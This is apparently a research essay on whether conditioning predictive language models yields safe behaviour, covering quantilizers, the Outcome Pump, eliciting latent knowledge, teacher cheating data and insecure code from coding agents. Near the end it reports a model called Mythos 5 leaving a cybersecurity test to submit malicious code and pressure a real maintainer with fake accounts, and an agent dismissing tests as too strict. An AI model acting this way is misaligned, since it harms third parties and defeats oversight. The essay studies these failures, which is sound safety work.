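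The equivalence holds for random strategies, but it doesn't make all quantilizers equally dangerous. The number q measures how much selection takes place, and any safety has to come from the trusted distribution. Ten bits of selection amount to picking one option from about a thousand. Those options are ways of twitching on the floor if the distribution consists of random commands to a robot's motors, but they are human attempts at making coffee if it consists of people steering the robot by joystick to make coffee.

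### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

Step 3 of Taylor's proof multiplies an inequality by the hidden cost, which is valid only if the cost is not negative. A negative cost is a hidden benefit, and ordinary conduct often has hidden benefits. Suppose that 90% of what a sales team does has a hidden cost of −5 because it builds goodwill, and the other 10% has a hidden cost of 55. The average hidden cost is 1. If the harmful 10% also scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from those actions, so its hidden cost is 55, although the bound would allow at most 10.

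*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q if people's demonstrations of the task have an average hidden cost of at most k and no action has a hidden benefit above c. With k = 1, c = 5 and q = 0.1, this bound is 55.

Carey also considered other assumptions. If hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either optimizing outright or copying the demonstrations, not from a quantilizer in between. If neither has a limit, only exact copying has any guarantee. This is a problem for the most ambitious uses, because an action with far-reaching consequences may do unlimited good or unlimited harm.

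Even when the guarantee applies, it is relative to the average harm under the trusted distribution, which may be unknown. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a billion units of harm adds 1,000 units to that average, but a few thousand demonstrations would almost certainly not include it.

Repeated use increases the risk here too, as MIRI notes. For example, customers might forgive a hard sell once but leave for good if it happens two quarters in a row. Staff left to themselves use the hardest-selling tenth of their tactics 10% of the time, and do so in both quarters 1% of the time. If those tactics score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied separately to each quarter uses them both times, which makes losing the customers 100 times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once, to plans covering both quarters, keeps the multiplier at 10 or less.

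Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward but scored points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the designer wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each environment, Carey trained an optimizer on the score, an imitator on human play, and quantilizers on the highest-scoring part of that play. The human records ranged from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts with the robot.

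The optimizers gamed the score every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player bounced the ball between the bumpers indefinitely. All the quantilizers did better than the optimizers, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation with the car and in pinball. Only the strictest quantilizer in the robot task, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than imitation. Pinball was the one environment where Carey's theory gave quantilizers a guarantee, because the bumper trick could only count against the player. Carey points out that a trained system only approximates a quantilizer and learns from a limited sample of human play, so the proofs may not apply to it. On this evidence, staying close to human conduct prevented the gaming, and the additional selection seldom improved on plain imitation.

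### How far conditioning moves the prior

P(T) also determines how far conditioning moves the distribution as a whole. The usual measure of this distance is KL divergence. To compute it, draw outcomes from the new distribution, take the natural logarithm of each one's new probability divided by its old probability, and average the results. The unit is the nat. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every surviving outcome by the same factor, 1/P(T), so the logarithm is the same for every draw:

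KL divergence = ln(1/P(T)) = −ln P(T)

Asking for slight growth moves the prior by 1.2 nats, and asking for tripled sales moves it by 7.4. An optimizer that picks a single quarter whose prior probability is one in a million moves it by 13.8.

Conditioning is the smallest change to the prior that makes the target certain. Any other distribution that contains only outcomes meeting the target has a divergence from the prior equal to −ln P(T) plus its divergence from the conditioned distribution, and a divergence is never negative. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain readings of scanned text, gives a short proof and uses it to justify keeping the relative probabilities of the stored readings. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, treat the result as a simple case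 of a general rule that beliefs should change as little as the new information allows.

This is good support for the claim that conditioning preserves what a model has learned, since no other method of guaranteeing the target preserves more. But the smallest possible change can still be large. Since 1/P(T) is e raised to the number of nats, each additional 2.3 nats loosens the bound on violations tenfold. For a constraint that people break 1% of the time, the bound is useless beyond 4.6 nats, that is, for any target that fewer than 1 in 100 quarters would meet.

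The number of nats also doesn't show which outcomes become more or less likely. If honest and forged quarters were equally likely to triple sales, at 0.06% each, conditioning on tripled sales would still move the prior by 7.4 nats, but the probability of forgery would stay at 1%.

The formulas fail for a target with a prior probability of zero, such as an exact value of a continuous quantity. Trésor and Lukashchuk give the example of two independent quantities, each following a bell curve centered on zero, that turn out to be exactly equal. Their most likely shared value is zero if "equal" means that their difference is 0, but the probability density at zero is 0 if it means that their ratio is 1. Trésor and Lukashchuk resolve this ambiguity by having the user also specify how to measure the distance between outcomes. A manager who wants two branches to grow equally can avoid it by stating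 a tolerance.

Prompts to language models have probabilities above zero, but often very small ones. In a forum comment, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey described a model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a human would write the prompt, which makes any guarantee very weak. The opening of a quarterly report, with a company name, a date and several sales figures, might have a probability far below one in a trillion, and the bound then places no limit on forgery. The odds rule is more informative because most of that improbability comes from details unrelated to forgery. If honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to have that name and to report on that date, those details leave the odds of forgery at 1 to 99, and the line about tripled sales raises them.

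## Which world the prior describes

The odds rule starts from the prior's rate of forgery, even if forgery is much rarer at the manager's company. The result therefore depends on what kind of world the prior describes, and a thought experiment about a burning building shows how hard that can be to determine.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands on tails. The pump has no mind or desires. If the specified outcome is too unlikely, the pump breaks down before that outcome happens.

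In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their elderly mother is trapped. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump is also set to make any future in which the user presses its Emergency Regret Button extremely unlikely, and a burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button. Ruling out explosions doesn't help, because the mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with such a device.

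The pump resets time until an outcome occurs, which is rejection sampling on the world instead of on text. It has no aims of its own and still produces a horrible violation, so the story looks like a counterexample to the argument for conditioning.

However, the user in Yudkowsky's story sets a separate chance of a reset for each outcome instead of giving the pump a yes-or-no target. Yudkowsky calls these settings the "future function". An outcome's final probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its chance of not triggering a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will end up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

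Suppose the mother has a one-in-ten chance of a rescue that takes her 30 meters from the building's center, and a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that throws her 100 meters. The result depends on what the user enters.

| What the user enters | Rescue compared with explosion |
|---|---|
| Reset unless she gets out | 100,000 to 1 |
| Chance of escaping a reset proportional to distance | 30,000 to 1 |
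| Chance of escaping a reset grows tenfold every 10 meters | 1 to 100 |

A plain target nearly always produces a rescue, and so does a gentle preference for distance. The steep function produces an explosion because the extra 70 meters multiply the explosion's weight by ten million, while the prior favors the rescue by a factor of only 100,000. A steep enough function amounts to optimization, since the prior hardly affects the result. Yudkowsky seems to have meant something like this, because he describes the future function as a way to get an outcome that tends to score as high as possible, and adds that a nuclear weapon would increase the mother's distance even more effectively.

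### Chance in the world and uncertainty about it

One commenter on the essay objected that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw people out. If the user gave the pump 20 minutes to get the mother 100 meters away, and had it reset 99.9% of the histories in which she wasn't, she would probably live. Something bizarre might be the only way to move her that far in five seconds. On this view, the essay is wrong to call all wishes unsafe, because only improbable ones are.

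A second reader at first took the pump for a malicious genie, then accepted that it was mindless and raised a better objection. The pump samples from physics rather than from anyone's expectations about fires, so the most likely way to change an outcome may look nothing like what a person would expect. This reader guessed that large-scale events are almost fully determined over a few minutes, so that any change would need an extremely unlikely accident among particles. A tiny spot of heat that sets off the gas might be less unlikely than whatever would bring the fire engine five minutes early. The first reader replied that a small disturbance could more easily change a firefighter's decision or corrupt the pump's sensors. Neither could show which accident was most likely.

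Part of the disagreement comes from using "probability" for two things. A bystander who gives the mother a 10% chance of rescue is mostly expressing ignorance about whether a neighbor has already called the fire department. Learning that a rescue happened would make the bystander much more confident that the neighbor called. But a pump that can only rerun events from the moment the user presses Enter can't change whether the neighbor called before then. If nobody did, there may be no fire engine on the road in any of the reruns, and the gas main might really be the most likely way out.

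The story doesn't settle which kind of probability the pump uses. Yudkowsky suggests that with a powerful enough pump, aliens might turn up at the right moment. A third reader noticed that they would have had to set out long before. This reader's best guess was that the pump samples from what a user should expect, given everything they have observed.

A language model resembles the bystander more than a pump that reruns physics. Its probabilities express uncertainty about which world produced the text, so conditioning on a rescue can change the probability it assigns to the neighbor's phone call. It also learns those probabilities from records of how people behave. The physical version of the story is therefore a poor guide to language models, though the first reader's point about improbable wishes still applies.

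In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He rejected this reading and pointed out that the central example isn't an AI. The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. He wrote that this complexity affects what it takes to make a machine *want* the right things, not what a machine could predict.

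The note is consistent with Porby's claim that a good predictor learns the constraints people leave unsaid. The essay holds that no safe wish is shorter than an entire human morality. Unlike the pump, however, a predictive model has a prior, which could contain most of that morality so that the wish doesn't have to.

### What a camera cannot distinguish

The pump stops resetting when its sensors register the outcome, so a sensor fault would stop it just as a rescue would. A language model shares this weakness, because a user can condition its predictions only on observations.

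The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. If the camera shows the diamond tomorrow morning, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility that the thief left a fake in its place. The model's predictions are identical in all of these cases, even if something inside the model distinguishes them. The Alignment Forum's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the open problem of training a model to report facts like these that the camera doesn't show.

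How much this matters depends on what the user does with the model. Suppose a thief undetectably swaps the diamond on one night in 10,000, and the diamond is safe on all the others. Conditioning on a normal picture in the morning leaves the chance of theft at one in 10,000, because the picture looks the same either way. Using a planner to search for the action that most reliably produces a picture of a diamond is much riskier, because showing the camera a screen with a diamond on it produces that picture more reliably than any lock. Hubinger and colleagues agree that using a predictor for direct planning would probably require some access to what it represents internally, and ask what people can safely do with it otherwise.

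Conditioning on an observation works poorly when honest explanations for it are rare. If the user also stipulates that professional thieves spent an hour alone in the vault, a picture of the diamond the next morning most likely shows a screen or a fake. A report of tripled sales has a similar problem, because inventing the figures is much easier than tripling sales.

The manager also sees the result only through the branch's own report, which won't mention forged orders even if they account for the quarter's growth. The manager could sample a hundred reports of strong growth, find no mention of forgery and wrongly conclude that the prior had supplied the missing constraint, when the reports were written by people who hide forgery. A safer request would include documents that tend to reveal forgery, such as an auditor's findings from a year later.

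### Fiction, parody and empty claims

Text departs further from the facts than camera footage does, because much of what people write isn't presented as fact. A text model can meet a condition with a novel, a joke or a boast, as long as the required words appear.

Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model began by writing that no single solution existed, then discussed what one might involve. This was a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title written at the time would most likely have contained no solution.

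They then put the words "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title. This time the output claimed to offer a full solution, with principles and strategies for designing AI systems, but nothing in it showed whether it was the best attempt the model could make. OpenAI had also trained this model further on human feedback, which makes the comparison somewhat harder to interpret. The base model mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorized text, although it too seemed to predict a document that would not deliver what the title promised.

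The researchers remark that a title such as "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' Day post as well as a serious request. The manager could make the same mistake with "How our branch tripled its sales in three months", which suits an advertisement or a motivational article better than an audited account.

Asking about the future makes this worse. The manager wants to know about next quarter, but every document in the training data comes from the past. The ones with next year's sales figures are forecasts, templates and exercises in accounting textbooks. A model might therefore continue a report dated next year as if someone had written it today and given it a future date.

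Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers said they weakly believed the model treated text about the future as fiction.

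### Narrowing the possibilities with more observations

Their main way to keep the model from predicting fiction is to condition on more observations, chosen so that a joke would rarely satisfy them all. Instead of giving only a title, a user could specify that the textbook stayed online for several days, that it didn't first appear on April 1, that reliable newspapers covered it, that other experts published detailed analyses, and that researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures.

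The odds rule shows why this can work quickly. Suppose that one in 500 documents claiming to solve a hard problem really does, and that an expert reviewer approves 90% of the real solutions and 1% of the others. Conditioning on the claim alone gives a real solution 0.2% of the time. Adding one favorable review raises this to about 15%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 94%.

The second review adds that much evidence only if it is independent. If the author of a hoax also wrote the reviews, ten of them may add no more than one. Each added observation also makes the whole set less probable, so a model may assign a higher probability to someone having typed the observations as a prompt than to all of them having happened. It might then continue with what that person would type next, producing a longer request instead of an answer.

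One way to prevent this is to use a second model to filter out conditions that look artificial. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can hide the artifice from a capable model for long, because some things are far easier to check than to produce. For example, a prompt writer can't supply the prime factors of a very large number that nobody has factored, but any model that can multiply can check whether the factors given are right. They put more hope in models that recognize a prompt as a prompt and still predict what would follow if its contents were real, which they think is plausible but don't claim to know how to ensure. They also expect that AI companies will have to solve the problem for commercial reasons, because a model that only extends prompts is useless.

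Conditions can also contradict each other or the real world. A video that subtly violates the laws of physics might lead a model to predict the next scene of an animated film. If the manager invents regional sales figures that don't add up to the stated total, a good predictor has reason to continue the text as a training exercise or as the records of a company that falsifies its accounts. Leaving the regional figures out avoids the contradiction, because the model fills them in itself. For images, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a second model's verdict that a picture contains a dog, so the user doesn't have to supply a convincing picture.

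### Attaching dates and addresses to the training text

Another remedy is to label every document in the training data with its date and web address. A user can then ask for a page from a particular site on a particular day, and the model is less likely to produce a parody from somewhere else. A future date in the label also differs from one in the text, which may be fictional.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without one. They then put different domains before the questions in a test of common sense. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 60.9% with the domain of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54.7% with no domain, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive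 content. With Wikipedia's domain, toxic output was several times less likely than from an ordinary model given no domain.

Addresses that the researchers made up also raised scores. When each task was given a suitable invented address, such as one for a nonexistent fact-quiz site, the average score over ten tests rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for a model trained with addresses, but only from 55.7% to 55.8% for a model trained without them. After further experiments with scrambled addresses and with topic labels, Gao and colleagues concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

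So an address can direct a model toward a kind of writing, and apparently toward more accurate answers. But the quiz site was invented and the model had no pages from it to learn from, so the address worked by resembling other addresses, not by identifying a trustworthy source. The manager could attach a regulator's address to a sales report and get something that reads like a regulatory filing, whether or not its figures are believable. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether addresses help a model separate honest reports from dishonest ones on the same site.

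Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that a date or address is just another observation that somebody could have faked or mislabeled. They advise developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training, so that the model has no reason to expect false ones. A user could then still get the model to accept a false label in a prompt, provided it has learned to predict the training data rather than whatever people type into it. For questions about the future, they suggest training on documents in date order, so that the model is always predicting what comes next. However, it would mostly practice on short intervals, which might not prepare it to forecast decades ahead.

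### Separating facts from claims

A newer proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), tries to remove the restriction to observations by converting the training text into two kinds of statement before a model learns from it. Most text would become a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown would be written in a plain factual form.

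Suppose a branch reports 12% growth. The training data would contain the statement that the branch reported 12% growth, which is true even if the figure is false. During training, a second component proposes explanations for the report, and one of them must always be that sales really grew by 12%. The model learns to give that hypothesis a probability based on how well it explains this report and the rest of the data. A user could then ask separately how likely forgery is given that sales *grew* and given that someone *said* they grew.

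Conditioning on real sales growth instead of reported growth would make a large difference in the manager's case. It would remove much of the reason to expect forged orders, which raise only reported sales. There would still be reason to expect threats against staff, because they can raise real sales.

Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for doing it. Outside mathematics and science, the data would contain few direct facts, so the model would have to learn what the factual form means mostly from hypotheses. They assume that it will, because a single fact often explains many claims more simply than a separate story for each, but they say this assumption needs testing. Their accuracy results describe what happens as computation grows without limit. They also acknowledge that a model might represent something internally that it can't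 express in words, in which case questions in the factual form wouldn't reveal it.

### What "realistic" has to mean

The manager's request works only if a realistic quarter is drawn from the probabilities that a well-informed observer would give to events at this company after learning that the target was really met. It isn't enough for the quarter to read like a genuine report or to be physically possible.

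Text can distort these probabilities in both directions. Company reports leave out forgery, while novelists and journalists seek it out because it makes a better story than an ordinary quarter. Suppose that staff forge orders in 1% of real quarters but in 30% of those that appear in fiction and news. If a prompt leads the model to draw on fiction and news a fifth of the time, forgery occurs in 6.8% of the quarters it generates, before anyone imposes a target. Conditioning on the target then multiplies odds that are already about seven times too high. The bound from the previous section would not reveal this error because it is relative to the model's own prior.

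The manager can partly check for this by comparing the model with outside records. If auditors examined several hundred past quarters at similar companies, the model should produce forgery about as often as they found it, both overall and among the quarters with strong growth. The check is only as reliable as the audits, and it is of little use for targets that no company in the records reached.

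## The difference between usual conduct and wanted conduct

Suppose the manager's model passes that check and produces forgery exactly as often as the auditors found it. The model then describes how sales staff behave, but the manager wants to know how they would act if they behaved well. An accurate prior supplies good conduct only where good conduct is already usual, so the manager can safely leave out only the constraints that people usually follow.

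### Kept, broken and untried constraints

A model that has learned how people behave in offices gives arson a tiny probability, because hardly anyone burns down their office. Very few sales targets make arson useful, so a manager who sets the model a target never has to mention it. Most unstated constraints are like this. Porby's *FAQ* advises users to let the system "fill in the gaps" in a request, and the system will fill gaps of this kind well.

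People approve of other constraints but often break them anyway. Programmers agree that software should resist attack but regularly ship software that doesn't. Employees agree that reports to head office should be candid but soften bad news when their jobs depend on it. A predictive model asked for a piece of work will mostly follow common practice, however well it has learned the rule.

Some constraints were never recorded because until recently nobody could break them. No salesperson could write to 400,000 customers overnight and build each letter around what that customer fears, so no company needed a rule against it. Such a campaign is rare in the prior only because people lacked the means to run it. A model planning one has to go by the nearest cases in its data, which are mass advertising and thoughtful personal letters. Both are acceptable, so neither comparison gives the model a reason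 to stop.

### Teachers who changed their students' answers

People can break a constraint they nearly always keep when they face one particular target. Most teachers would never alter a child's answer sheet, but *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's public elementary school classrooms each year. The estimate is based on the answers that students in grades 3 to 7 gave to every question of a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

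Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that answers had been altered. The first was a large gain that faded. Altered answers raise this year's scores without teaching the students anything, so the same students should gain unusually little the next year, or fall back. The second was a set of answers that the students were unlikely to have produced themselves. A class looked suspicious if many students gave the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, if their answers agreed more than their past scores would predict, if the agreement was concentrated on a few questions, or if students missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

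Suspicious answers and large, fading gains can each appear by chance. The two are almost unrelated in ordinary classrooms, but among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, the share with large, fading gains rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat relationship from the ordinary classrooms to this group and counted any classrooms above the projected share as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms on any one test, depending on the cutoffs, and in 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests.

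These figures are probably too low. When the researchers altered answer sheets themselves to test the method, it detected three corrected answers for a quarter of the class only 4% of the time.

The same estimates give a rough idea of what happens when someone selects classrooms for their results. The number of cheats divided by the size of each group is about 10% for the top fifth of classrooms, 21% for the top tenth and 36% for the top twentieth. The ranking counts how much of a gain faded as well as how large it was, which helps to single out cheats, so a ranking by gains alone would concentrate them less. But the share of cheats rises as selection gets stricter, as the odds rule predicts for a breach that helps to reach the target.

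A retest confirmed that the method was finding real cheats. In spring 2002, the Chicago school system let the two economists help choose classrooms for a second test a few weeks after the first, using a different version of the exam given by specially trained staff. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports results for 117 classrooms. The table gives reading scores for the main groups, except the random group, whose scores combine reading and math. A typical student gains about 15 points a year on the reading scale.

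| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| No unusual gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Anyone who rewarded the biggest reported gain in reading would have picked the first group, whose students had learned about as much as the random group's. The second group's students had learned the most. The contrast was weaker in math, where 19.3 points remained in the first group and 25.5 in the second. The table doesn't show what share of all large gains came from cheating, because the researchers chose the groups by their answer patterns.

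Cheating also depended on the stakes. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and holding back students in certain grades who missed a minimum score. In classrooms whose past results were well below average, the two policies raised the rate of cheating by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively. The average rate by the same strict definition was 1.1%. Classrooms with strong past results showed no significant change.

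An accurate model of schools would reproduce this pattern, so describing the pressure in a prompt makes the model more likely to predict misconduct. If a manager mentions that head office will close the branch unless sales recover, forged orders become more likely even before the manager states a target.

Some of the good conduct in the records exists only because misconduct took a lot of work. Classrooms that combined two grades took two versions of the test, with different correct answers, and were 65% less likely to cheat than single-grade classrooms. An AI system that can alter any number of records in a moment doesn't face that extra work, so the human rate of cheating may be a poor guide to what it would do.

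### Code that works and is insecure

Software offers a clear test for models because a program can do everything the user asked and still be insecure. It may let an attacker read private files, for example, and a user who only checks whether the program works will not notice.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 research that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the security-relevant completions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. At the time, Copilot ran on Codex, which OpenAI had trained to predict public code. Its completions therefore give a fairly direct view of a predictive prior, which contained the habits of the programmers who wrote that code.

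Later benchmarks give whole tasks to coding agents, which are models that can read a project, edit its files and run the result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features from open-source projects that human programmers had first written with a security flaw, which was later fixed. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security, and ran separate tests for function and for the flaw. The best combination of agent and model, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was also secure for only 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its working solutions were open to attack.

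*SecureVibeBench* (2025) recreated situations in which people had introduced memory errors into C and C++ programs. The best agent wrote code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

Newer models have improved more at function than at security. Wu and colleagues turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. An agent had to fill in a missing function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of the project, from instructions that described only what the code should do. Hidden security tests then actually attacked the finished program. Each pair of function and security tests was accepted only if the repaired version of the original code passed both and the flawed version passed only the function test. Six leading agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure on 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest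 score.

One task was to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote the service, then wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they exposed. In hidden tests, the service passed all 14 for function but failed all four for security, because the standard file reader it used also creates program objects if the uploaded file contains hidden instructions to do so. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader.

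These rates would be far too pessimistic as estimates for ordinary code, because the researchers picked tasks that at least one human had gotten wrong, and Wu and colleagues favored the hard ones. But that choice is useful for the argument about priors because it isolates constraints that people are known to break.

The results also differ greatly by type of flaw. Together, the six agents wrote working, secure code for 34.3% of the memory-safety tasks, where the defense is usually a check on the line being written. They did so for only 2.4% of the tasks where the program had to refuse to contact certain internal addresses, and 0.7% of those where it had to withhold certain data. Wu and colleagues observe that careful code includes the local checks anyway, whereas the other defenses are unstated policies about who may see or do what. A model thus supplies an unstated constraint when following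 it is part of what usually counts as good work, but mostly fails to when the constraint depends on what the user would want.

Surrounding code also seems to matter. For every model, the share of solutions that were both working and secure was at least as high when the model rebuilt a large part of a project as when it filled a gap in existing code. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap makes the model more likely to reproduce the original, vulnerable version. If they are right, the surrounding code conditions the model on the kind of programmer who introduced the vulnerability.

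The recent agents all had extensive training beyond prediction, including on instructions and rewards, so they only partly test the argument for conditioning. Their insecure code could come from the prior or from rewards for passing tests that don't check security, a possible cause raised by Wu and colleagues. Their security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found signs of both. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory with the flaw intact, as expected from a prior built on human code. Kimi K3 treated the instructions as complete and, when its own tests turned up something suspicious, sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. This looks more like a result of training on specifications.

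### Asking for security outright

Wu and colleagues tested how much of the failure came from not mentioning security in the tasks. They reran four of the agents with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
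| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

Three of the agents were evidently able to secure many more tasks, but did so only when someone asked. Even with that reminder, most tasks stayed insecure, and the policies about withholding data and refusing addresses stayed near the bottom.

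Security hints worked less well for Zhao and colleagues. They either had agents identify the likely weakness first or told them which weakness the task involved. Security improved, but the share of working solutions fell by 7 points. The models were older and the hints longer, and either might explain why the drop was larger than in the newer experiment.

### Knowing that an act is harmful

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that models can also recognize much more serious constraints and break them anyway. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that a model called Mythos 5 went outside a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

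In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its rate of attack didn't change. With 16 such edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

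Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

These models are also far from pure predictors. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good behavior may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though testing this would require details of the training. The experiment still undermines the inference from good answers to good conduct, which Porby relied on when citing GPT-4's social advice.

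Mythos 5 also had to judge whether the people it was dealing with were real. It often decided, for bad reasons, that they were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. People almost never have to settle this question before deciding whether to deceive someone, so human records offer little guidance on it and contain no settled habit of caution for a model to learn.

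### Conditioning on good conduct as well

A defender of conditioning can reply that the manager need not accept usual conduct. The manager can ask for a quarter in which sales grew and nobody forged an order, or for code that works and resists attack. The prior contains plenty of honest quarters and secure programs.

The Chicago retest supports this reply. The classrooms that met both conditions, large gains and ordinary answer patterns, kept their reading gains in full. But someone first had to know that cheating was a danger and work out what traces it leaves, which took Jacob and Levitt four measures of the answer patterns. The manager therefore still has to list the constraints that people often break.

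The manager could instead ask for good conduct in general, such as a quarter that a strict auditor would approve of. That request gets the manager the usual conduct of people whom others describe as good. The security reminder was a similar general condition. It helped, but it brought in what programmers ordinarily mean by secure code, which covers memory checks better than decisions about whose data to reveal.

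The added condition also makes the whole target less probable. In the Chicago figures the drop is small, because about 64% of the top twentieth of classrooms got there honestly. The drop is larger for the manager who wants sales to triple. In the earlier example, 990 honest quarters and 5,000 forged ones met that target, so ruling out forgery makes the target about six times less probable. Rejection sampling then needs about six times as many attempts, and the bound on every constraint the manager still hasn't named becomes about six times looser.

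The looser bound can reflect a real increase in risk. Suppose that managers threatened their staff in 120 of those 5,990 quarters, or 2%, and that none of the 120 involved forgery. Once the manager excludes forgery, the same 120 make up 12% of the remaining quarters with tripled sales. Excluding the most common dishonest method makes the other dishonest methods a larger share of the successes, so a manager who names one constraint has more reason to name the next.

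Asking a model for the conduct of good people doesn't work when a constraint is one nobody has faced before, because no such conduct is on record. Here a model's judgment may be more useful than its forecasts. A developer could have the model draft a plan, ask it in a separate session whether the plan would harm anyone, and discard the plan if the answer is yes. This is rejection sampling with the model's answer as the added condition, and the AISI replays give some reason to think it would catch plans that the model would otherwise carry out. It would also have let some attacks through, since Mythos 5 needed about four added pieces of evidence before it called the attack harmful and out of bounds more often than not.

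## What happens when the target is improbable

A manager who rules out forged orders, then threats, then every other known abuse ends up with a target that hardly any quarter meets. Conditioning on this target still returns a quarter as long as the prior gives some probability to one that qualifies. But as ordinary, honest successes become rare, the results increasingly come from unusual cases, which involve misconduct, good luck, the model's own mistakes, or the possibility that somebody made the target up.

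### Luck

Suppose a worker can take a safe action that always pays 5, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble's average payoff is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. A predictive model trained on many workers' choices and conditioned on a payoff of 10 picks the gamble every time, because the safe action never pays 10. It would do the same even if only one worker in a million had gambled.

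This is correct as a forecast, since anyone known to have won 10 did gamble. But it is bad advice, because conditioning on the win selects for lucky rolls as well as the decision to gamble, and the user controls only the decision. A user who gambles faces the usual odds and loses 8 on average.

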